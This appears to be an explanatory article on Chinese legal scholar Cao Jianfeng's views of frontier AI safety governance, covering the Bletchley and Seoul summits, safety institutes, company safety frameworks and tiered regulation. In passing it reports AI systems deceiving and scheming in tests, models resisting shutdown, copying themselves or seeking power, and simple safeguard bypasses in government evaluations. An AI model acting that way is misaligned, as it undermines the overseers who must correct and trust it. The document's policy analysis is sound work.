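# Cao Jianfeng on frontier AI safety governance and catastrophic risk

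## Who Cao Jianfeng is and the international safety debate he writes about

Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰), who also publishes as Jeff Cao, is a Chinese legal scholar who writes about the law, ethics and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). He worked from 2015 to 2026 at Tencent Research Institute, the Chinese internet company's in-house think tank, and now teaches at Shenzhen University Law School. Some of his work is about how governments and companies should guard against the worst harms that the most capable AI models could cause. Governments first took up that problem together at a summit in England in November 2023. The later summits, testing bodies and company promises are the background to his proposals.

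### Career and writings

The Berggruen Institute's short biographical page, *Jianfeng Cao*, gives the main facts of Cao's career. He holds a doctorate in law from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. At Shenzhen he is an associate professor and a fellow of the university's Institute for Law and Technology. He belongs to the AI ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and is vice-chair of the equivalent committee in the Shenzhen association. He is an expert member of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance, which brings companies, officials and academics together on AI policy.

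Catastrophic risk was not always prominent in Cao's work. His World Economic Forum profile from his Tencent years, *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*, lists AI ethics alongside platform regulation, data protection, blockchain and the metaverse, but does not list AI safety separately.

Tencent builds large AI models, so for most of his career Cao wrote about AI rules while working for a company those rules would bind. This matters more for some of his arguments than others, though it doesn't make them wrong. In January 2026 he argued that regulation must stay "lightweight and flexible", a position that also suits developers, but his suggestion that outside experts should test very powerful models before release would slow developers down and require them to give up some secrecy.

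He sets out his views on the most capable models mainly in three recent texts. In *2026大模型伦理深度观察* (roughly, "A close look at the ethics of large models, 2026"), Cao (2026) reviewed the previous year's work on understanding how models reason, on deception by AI systems, on company safety policies and on possible AI consciousness. He published it in January as a senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute.

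The second text, "From Principle to Practice: Value Alignment in AI Ethics and Governance", is an English article in the *German Law Journal* about value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims and behaviour consistent with human goals, values and ethics. Shenzhen University Law School's *成果推介* (2026), a notice of new faculty publications, confirms that Cao is the author. The issue belongs to the journal's 2025 volume, but the article is better read as a statement of his views in early 2026. It discusses a document from January 2026, and one of the issue's editors announced the issue only on 27 April 2026, in Towfigh (2026), *Special Issue »Comparative A.I. Law«*. Cao returned to AI governance in a third text, an article from August 2026.

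Cao was one of the expert advisers on *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on superintelligent AI. He was not one of its writers, so its conclusions are not evidence of his own views. In his three texts, Cao comments only briefly on the safety summits.

### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer are. This relative definition suits a political declaration, but a statute must make clear which companies it covers, so legislators have looked for a measurable threshold. Cao describes one example, California's SB 53 of September 2025, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This number is easy to check, but it measures the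 computation used to train a model and only indirectly what the model can do.

Catastrophic risk, or extreme risk, is the possibility of very large-scale harm from AI. Such harm could result from misuse, such as a person using a model to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It could also result from loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily correct. These risks need different policies, because screening users and blocking dangerous requests may stop a terrorist but do little about a system that pursues an aim nobody gave it.

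*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), an influential paper published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems. The word "irreversible" excludes failures of control that operators can recover from, such as when a model ignores an instruction to stop and they then switch it off. The co-authors included three prominent figures from Tsinghua University: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI scientist Zhang Ya-Qin. Cao's journal article cites Zhang on the need for engineers to put alignment research first. Concern about extreme risk was by then established among senior Chinese researchers, so Cao did not have to look abroad for it.

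### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. According to *首个全球性AI声明*, a Chinese news report from Huanqiu, he also used the visit to promote China's Global AI Governance Initiative, issued less than two weeks before.

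The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration recognised that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to their own circumstances, and meet again. In a briefing the following week, *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations described the agreement to support safety research as the central result. The declaration was not binding. It set no limits on models, gave no one a right of inspection and imposed no penalty for inaction. Meyer's (2023) headline, *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, is a fair assessment.

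In a less noticed agreement on the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that states should take part in testing new models before and after release. China had joined the statement about the danger but was not part of this agreement.

The second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted together on 21 and 22 May 2024, followed the same pattern. GZERO Media's *Bletchley leaders gather in Seoul* described it beforehand as a check on progress since Bletchley. Ten countries and the European Union adopted a leaders' declaration. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union then signed a ministers' statement, in which they planned to work out when a model's risks become severe, for example when it could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight. China attended the ministers' session but signed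 neither text.

Chinese participants still attended the summit. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, was one of ten academic and civil society groups there. Its head, Brian Tse, spoke in the ministers' session, where participants discussed the work of the new safety institutes and the interim findings of an international scientific report on advanced AI that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

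The more concrete result at Seoul was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by sixteen companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and one Chinese firm, Zhipu AI. Tencent was not among them. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks, decide in advance what level of risk it would regard as intolerable, and explain how it would stay below that level. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each was to publish a safety framework setting this out before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

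The last promise is strong on paper because it covers development as well as release. But the companies made it voluntarily, and each chooses its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it. Not all of them published a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists four further companies that had joined and twelve that had published a policy by 2025. Zhipu was not one of the twelve.

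Cao refers to these commitments in his January article, though he names neither Seoul nor Bletchley. He writes that leading foreign AI companies have signed the "international version" of the commitments and published their own frameworks, then turns to a separate Chinese set. At least one Chinese developer, Zhipu, also signed the international version at the start, accepting the duty to set thresholds and to stop if it could not meet them. Cao leaves out Zhipu's case, which would show most directly what the Seoul commitments mean for a Chinese company.

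Later summits moved away from catastrophic risk, and their names changed to match. France held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, where China and about sixty other signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign. India followed with an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. Neither summit made the Seoul commitments binding.

Official Chinese language on the subject has meanwhile become more direct. In a speech at the World AI Forum in 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The speech is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. MIRI gathered such statements to show that China is open to an agreement.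 Xi also asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, which need institutions able to run them.

### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain announced the first, now called the AI Security Institute, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024) describes an early round of tests on five language models already in public use. Staff asked the models expert-written questions on chemistry and biology, set them hacking exercises, and gave them tasks that required a series of actions without human help. They also tried to bypass the models' safeguards. Several models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology but failed the harder hacking exercises. Simple attempts to bypass the safeguards worked on all five.

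The capability results are long out of date, but the method remains the basic one. Its main limit is still that the British institute is not a regulator. It depends largely on companies' cooperation for early access to their models, and it cannot forbid a release.

At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to link such institutes in a network. Waite (2024), in *World leaders still aren’t taking the ‘extreme risks’ of AI seriously*, reported that experts doubted this would be enough. The network began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, not including China. Priorities then shifted in the two leading countries. The British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and a few months later the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have continued to test models.

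China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which made its international debut around the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace it to a circle of well-connected scholars and policy experts in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Unlike the British institute, which is part of government and has its own technical staff, the association joins existing universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies. Its Chinese name, which describes a "research network", is therefore more accurate than its English one. At first, its main tasks were to represent China abroad and advise at home. Some members, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluate models, but the association did not begin as a central testing body. Cao mentions it because it issued safety commitments in July 2025, which 22 Chinese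 developers had signed by the time he wrote.

In his journal article, Cao calls such institutes an emerging global trend, citing the United States, Britain and Singapore, and suggests that China could do something similar by creating a dedicated body with the power to review or audit high-risk systems. He does not mention the association there, although it had existed for about a year, perhaps because he did not regard it as an equivalent. The body he has in mind would also be stronger than the British institute, because its inspectors could examine a system's design and, if necessary, its source code.

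Cao writes briefly but approvingly about the summits. He groups them and the institutes with the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the United Nations' Global Digital Compact as signs of a growing consensus that AI needs global institutions, and he says the summits focus on catastrophic risk from frontier models. He is less hopeful that such institutions will come soon. Drawing on another scholar, he observes that states have tended to build bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency in times of crisis, and that AI has not yet produced a crisis clear enough to force them to cooperate. Rivalry makes cooperation harder, because each side wants safety but doesn't want to fall behind.

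Cao suggests that alignment could serve as common ground, because presumably nobody wants an AI system that humans cannot control. China and the United States both endorsed that aim at the Bletchley summit, which supports his view. But they did not agree on who may test whose models, and a shared interest in alignment does not settle that question.

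## How he describes extreme risk

Cao says little about how likely humans are to lose control of an AI system, or how much harm that could do. His latest account is the August 2026 article for *Qunzhong* (群众), a magazine of the Communist Party's committee in Jiangsu province. Its title translates roughly as "When algorithms take part in decisions, how can we ensure safety?" The decisions he discusses are mostly ordinary ones, such as which news people see, whether they get a loan and whether an employer reads their CV.

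### Loss of control at the end of a list

In the August article, Cao writes that algorithms may make errors, drift off course, produce bias and discrimination, be misused, deceive humans and "even" (甚至) escape control. He says the effects are often significant and large in scale, and may reach thousands upon thousands of people. He gives no probability or date, and he does not explain how a system would get from deceiving its users to escaping their control, or from there to a catastrophe.

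A faulty credit-scoring system could plausibly affect thousands of people, but an engineered pandemic would affect far more. Cao describes the effects of everything on the list in the same way, so a reader cannot tell that the last two dangers might be much worse than the others.

He comes closest to explaining how extreme risks arise later in the article, where he warns that small faults can grow into major accidents and local deviations into systemic risk. Industrial accidents often happen this way, when operators miss early signs of trouble. Deception is harder to catch early, because a model that hides its aims may behave well until it has a reason not to, leaving operators few small faults to notice.

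The format partly explains this brevity. The article is a short essay, one of three on AI that the magazine ran together under matching titles, so the editors may have set Cao's topic. But in the first of the three, Tang Shiqi, dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, asked whether humans could avoid surrendering their place as masters of the world, so Cao could probably have said more about extreme risk if he had wanted to.

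### What he makes of the extinction warnings

In his journal article, Cao cites an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years, and notes that Hinton had raised the figure. He also describes how disaster could happen, crediting the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with human-level ability in every field, might have aims that differ from those of its makers. It could then acquire enough resources to override human control and pursue its own aims. Cao's dates for AGI come from the heads of AI companies, whose forecasts ranged from the end of 2025 to about 2030.

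Cao takes the figure, the route and the dates from other people, and he is more guarded when speaking for himself. He says a misaligned AGI could "theoretically" threaten humanity's existence, and he recommends "monitoring even low-probability high-impact scenarios". "Low-probability" is the closest he comes to giving his own estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with Hinton's. Engineers would not call a one-in-ten chance of disaster low for a bridge or a reactor. Cao does not say which estimate he believes.

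Cao's own list of the risks of handing decisions to AI begins with false information and bias, followed by misaligned goals and unemployment, and ends with existential threats. So he accepts that extinction is possible and worth preparing for, but he doesn't adopt anyone's view of how likely it is.

The journal article is also more specific about dangerous behaviour. In it, Cao mentions models that seek power, copy themselves, avoid shutdown or help with biological and cyber attacks. In the shorter August text, he mentions only deception, misuse and loss of control, each in a word or two. The difference probably has more to do with his audience than with a change in his views, since he wrote the journal article for legal academics and the August text for a party magazine. His three main texts all date from a period of about eight months, which is too short to show whether his tone has changed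 since the Bletchley summit in 2023.

### Where he stands among Chinese writers

Some Chinese experts are much more alarmed. Zeng Yi, a Renmin University professor who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, spoke at the World Peace Forum there on 4 July 2026. According to the news site Guancha (2026), in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, he said the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, because people had not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He also argued that nobody could ever build an AI system that was mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never let AI make decisions for them.

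Like Cao, Zeng gave no probability, but the two disagree about delegating decisions to algorithms. Cao lets algorithms advise and even decide if people can review and overrule them, but he reserves the final decision for humans when life, liberty or other major interests are at stake. Zeng thinks the loss of control begins when people give up responsibility for their decisions. In his view, a doctor who signs whatever the machine recommends has already lost control, even though the doctor has formally followed Cao's rule.

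The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is calmer about extreme risk. Its 58-page report from November 2025, as described in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, prioritizes risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control over AGI gets "medium-low" priority, since CAICT considers it very severe but unlikely in the near term. Chatbot data leaks are less serious but rank higher, at medium, because they are common. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

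Cao's phrase about low-probability, high-impact scenarios puts him close to this position. CAICT's scheme moves a danger up the list only as the technology matures, which is a weakness because there may be little time left to prepare by then. The ranking is also a year old, and both likelihood and maturity change as models improve.

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, asks instead who gains from each description of the danger. Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that defining AI risk "has itself become a new arena for international competition". She writes that the United States, by stressing existential risk from frontier models, presents its companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics, where it has regulatory experience, while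 China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

Dong does not deny that the risks are real, and she still wants solid technical research and safeguards. But her argument applies to Cao too. If risk is thought to lie in sensitive uses, a developer like Tencent faces somewhat less scrutiny before a bank or hospital uses its model. Her argument helps explain why governments prioritize different risks, but it cannot settle whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon, which testers have to find out by experiment.

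The closest comparison is with Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who is also a lawyer. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou, citing the scientists' warnings about superintelligence, wants a new legal power for the State Council, China's central government, to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Cao cites the same kind of warning in his journal article, but he does not ask for such a power in his August article.

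Cao advised on a Fudan University report that conflicts with his own view on one central point. In it, Yang and colleagues imagine a contract between humans and superintelligent AI, under which each AI system and each person would have an equal vote on changes to the terms. Cao writes in August that AI systems are products and must never have legal personhood.

### Ranking by use and ranking by capability

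Cao proposes tiered governance (分级分类治理) for this wide range of dangers. In the August article, he argues that because algorithmic decisions differ so much in risk, regulators should set high standards and supervise strictly where the use is risky, and allow plenty of freedom elsewhere. He names credit, hiring and medicine as high-risk settings, and he insists that judges, not algorithms, must decide court cases. His five safeguards build on this ranking.

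To apply the tiers, a regulator asks what a system is deciding, for whom, and what happens if it is wrong. The answers depend on the setting, so the same model can fall into two tiers. A hospital that uses the model to decide which patients to treat first would face strict rules, while a shop that uses it to write advertisements would face few.

Ranking by capability is based on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Testers might measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, and one that scored high would need stronger protection even if its developer sold it only as an office assistant. Leading AI companies set capability thresholds on this principle.

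China also has some experience with this approach. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and, according to AI Safety in China, rated two of them high risk and nine medium. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT could rate the models without knowing where anyone would use them.

The two rankings can give opposite results. Suppose a company releases a general model as a writing and study assistant. No bank, court or hospital uses it, so on Cao's ranking it belongs in a low tier. But the model can also guide a person with little training towards making a dangerous pathogen, and its advertised use gives the regulator no reason to check for this. Once someone asks for that help, the use is plainly high-risk, but by then the model is already available. If the company has published the model's weights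 (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy and the company cannot withdraw it.

A capability test before release could catch the problem, but it would not catch a simple program that scores loan applications and rejects people because of where they live. That program has no dangerous abilities, yet it can harm many people, and Cao's ranking would put it in the strictest tier.

### The case for his approach and the case against it

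Ranking by use fits how China already regulates AI. According to a commentary in China Daily, regulators stepped in when particular applications began to cause public concern, starting with the recommendation algorithms on digital platforms. Du Yanyong, who wrote the third essay in *Qunzhong*, supports the same tiering and points to ethics-review rules that ten government departments issued in March 2026. The rules list AI activities that need a second review by experts. Du regards these activities as high-risk and wants them strictly supervised throughout their life cycle, which could bring checks forward to the development stage.

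Ranking by use also has practical advantages. Customers who are refused a loan know which bank to complain to, and a court can compare the bank's decisions. Capability is harder to define. Yang and colleagues, who compare several ways of organising AI ethics, warn that the boundaries between levels of ability are blurred and that risk can jump suddenly. They consider ranking by use the most workable approach for policymakers.

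Even if ranking AI systems by use is workable, it may not be ready to apply. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Yang and colleagues note that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of those standards. European lawmakers also did not rely on ranking by use alone, since the Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

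The main objection is that a regulator has to know the risky uses in advance. Yang and colleagues make this point and describe a case that shows how hard this is, even when the harm is to one person. Jonathan Gavalas, an American, became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself two months later, and his father has sued Google. A regulator listing high-risk settings might not think to include private conversation with a general chatbot.

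The objection is stronger for catastrophic risk, because there may be no chance to correct the list after a catastrophe. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a paper from the Central Party School, Weng (2025) criticises existing research for treating AI as an ordinary social risk. Weng uses the image of an AI "Chernobyl" and calls for safety thresholds and planning for the worst case. Such planning has to start before there is a record of harm from each use.

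The danger may also spread quickly from the best-equipped attackers to less skilled ones. Yao and Zhang, the Tsinghua scientists who signed the 2024 warning in *Science*, met Yoshua Bengio and others in London in April 2026. In a joint statement, which Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research summarises in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), they warned that groups with limited technical skill could have some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. These groups would get this power from the capabilities of the models they can obtain, whatever use the developers intended.

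Cao raises this problem in his journal article, where he asks how rules written for particular applications could govern an autonomous agent that does not fit a single domain. His answer there is to build values into the system from the start. He also suggests that developers of frontier AI report regularly on their safety work, and that companies put every model "above a certain capability" through rigorous checks. These suggestions would cover the writing assistant in the example, which his August ranking would miss. But he does not explain how to measure that capability, or which test result should stop a release.

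## The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AI companies have been working on both problems since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. METR had introduced the idea that year, and companies later promised at Seoul to publish such frameworks. Most frameworks cover only very large-scale dangers and leave out harms like that of the biased loan program, though Cohere and NVIDIA also include unlawful discrimination in theirs.

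### From a dangerous capability to a release decision

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for AI help with biological weapons. A company begins with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe. In this case, someone who wants to make a pathogen gets the expertise they lack from a chatbot.

The company then sets a capability threshold. Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole production process through connected equipment without human intervention.

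For the High level, OpenAI compares the model's help with what novices could do using the tools of 2021. The fixed date matters because if testers compared each model only with the one before, each might seem to add little, even if the whole series had brought novices most of the way to building a weapon.

The next step is testing. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they measure related abilities. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran "uplift trials" to see how much the model helped novices. It also checked whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and how well it answered a public set of biology questions.

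Such tests can easily underestimate a model, because it may do much better when testers let it reason step by step or take the best of several attempts. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its first-year tests lacked these basic techniques, though it thought a serious underestimate was unlikely.

If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic planned four layers against misuse: limits on who gets access, filters that scan requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a quick response when someone finds a way around the filters. A thief who copied the model's weights could run it without these safeguards, so the company also needs strong security.

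In 2026 Anthropic tested its biological weapons filters by building an automated system to attack them, and compared the results with those of outsiders it paid to find weaknesses. By its own assessment, reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal of at least matching the outsiders' combined results almost three months early.

The company then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. Finally, the company reports what it found. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the remaining danger and explains whether the benefits justify it.

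These steps partly address how to measure capability, but not which test result should stop a release. Anthropic dropped fixed tests in October 2024 because its most accurate ones changed too often, and began requiring staff to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other companies. Outsiders can check a score more easily than an argument, but the score may soon measure the wrong thing.

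### How the three frameworks differ

The table compares OpenAI's and DeepMind's 2025 frameworks, as METR quotes and classifies them, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research |
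| First biological threshold | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and using, a potentially catastrophic weapon |
| Promise to stop | No release at the High level without sufficient safeguards; safeguards during development at the Critical level | Conditions for halting both release and development | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |

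The three companies' first biological thresholds are similar, but their approaches to loss of control differ. DeepMind and Anthropic set thresholds for misaligned systems. OpenAI set one for AI self-improvement, but treated models that hide their abilities, copy themselves or resist shutdown as a subject for research.

All three companies apply their own rules to themselves. At OpenAI, for example, an internal group approves the threat models. OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework. According to a machine-generated summary in traeai's *OpenAI’s Frontier Governance Framework*, the new framework builds on the Preparedness Framework and explains how OpenAI's practices fit Californian and European rules.

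### Cao's account of the frameworks

Cao's January 2026 article describes all three frameworks in the versions then in force (Anthropic's 2.2, OpenAI's 2 and DeepMind's 3.0). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) had listed the same versions two months earlier. Cao's summary is detailed and mostly accurate. He explains Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous, and traces them to the biosafety levels used in laboratories.

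Cao approves of the frameworks and calls them the three leading examples of AI safety governance abroad. He thinks they are converging, because all three companies use capability thresholds, several layers of defence and regular testing, and all concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. He writes that companies have moved from classifying a model by what it "is" to what it "can do". Seven months later, in his August article, he proposed ranking AI by its use.

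Some of the details Cao reports suggest that the companies' frameworks are not converging. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main list of tracked risks in April 2025, whereas DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is much the same danger, in September.

Cao also gives two explanations for Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to use its third level of safeguards for the first time, on Claude Opus 4. In his section on deception, he describes an outside test in which an early version of the model schemed and lied, and writes that it "therefore" (因此) reached the third level. In his section on the frameworks, he attributes the decision to the model's growing knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second explanation fits Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for deception. A reader who saw only the first would wrongly think that Anthropic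 had acted because of a sign of possible loss of control rather than a risk of misuse.

The only clause Cao flags as controversial lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. He doesn't say whether he objects, but he lists OpenAI's conditions. The company must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

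Cao's most important omission is the companies' promise to stop development under certain conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. METR counted all three companies among those with conditions for halting both development and release. Cao explains when a company must do more safety work, and he reports that OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High-level model. But he never mentions that a company might have to stop developing a model if that safety work fails.

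He also leaves out the one substantive change in version 2.2, which narrowed the security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect a third-level model against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that dangerous users were more likely to get past its filters than to obtain stolen weights. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied the standard.

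### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced this commitment in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, six weeks after Cao's article appeared. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet that industry-wide standard alone.

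It argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. But every company can reason this way, and then none of them stops. Each company also stands to profit from continuing while it judges how careless its rivals are.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may drop this requirement once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers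 a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably when a delay would matter most.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models already create much of the danger, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. The company must also publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use this argument without drawing attention, but the decision still stays inside the company.

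Anyone who offers the frameworks as a model for governments now has to specify a version. Anthropic's version 2.2 includes a duty to stop when safeguards are inadequate. Version 3.4 has a much narrower duty to stop, but provides for fuller reporting and more outside review. Cao's point that the frameworks share a focus on cyberattacks also no longer fits Anthropic well, because version 3.4 has no separate threshold for them.

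California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Such a law can hold a company to its promises, but the company decides much of what it promises. Cao warns against rigid rules because testing methods soon go out of date, and Anthropic's repeated revisions of its framework support him. But they don't show that a duty to stop is too rigid, since a regulator could keep the duty while updating the tests. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough.

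### A moving threshold and the outside evaluators

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining its threshold for automated AI research. The fear is that AI systems could speed up their own development so much that every other danger arrives before people can prepare. Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. On 10 February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It rewrote its safety policy two weeks later.

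By July, one way to meet the threshold was for overall AI progress to double its previous pace, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. Steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that in that case the trend might continue rather than accelerate.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but an outsider could not have determined from a test score whether the company had met the threshold.

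Outside evaluators can help with this. Anthropic gave some of them access similar to an employee's in October 2026, and OpenAI let evaluators work from inside the company in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This was an advance on self-assessment, because METR had seen much of Anthropic's private evidence and publicly questioned its judgement.

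However, the public could not check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Its review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered, too late to serve as a check before their release.

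At the end of November, Anthropic slowed down even though it hadn't promised to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that its shares jumped on the news.

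Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the company's steps voluntary, which means it can reverse them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explained that he still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but wants development to go more slowly. He proposed legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development. So the head of the company that published the first framework doesn't think voluntary frameworks are enough.

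## What he proposes for China and Chinese companies

In his August 2026 article, Cao proposes five safeguards for algorithmic decisions, which he likens to seat belts. He doesn't rely on voluntary company promises alone, because some of the safeguards would need new legal duties. Others are work for companies to do internally. Most of the five fall on the developers of AI systems and the firms that offer those systems to users.

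### Explanations and built-in values

In August, Cao proposed that companies tell people when they are reading AI-generated content or dealing with an AI system, and explain an algorithm's decision when necessary. For credit, hiring and medicine, he wants rules requiring companies to explain a decision more fully the more it affects someone. A rejected loan applicant might then learn that the system had misread her income, and could contest the result.

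Cao does not ask companies to publish source code or trade secrets. This is compatible with his earlier suggestion that government inspectors could examine source code if necessary, because an inspector can keep it confidential.

He also expects transparency to help address deception by AI systems and give researchers first-hand data on safety risks. That seems optimistic, since an explanation written for a loan applicant contains little that a safety researcher could use. Researchers need test results and records of what a model did, and Cao doesn't ask for either in August. His journal article comes closer by suggesting that frontier developers report regularly on their safety work.

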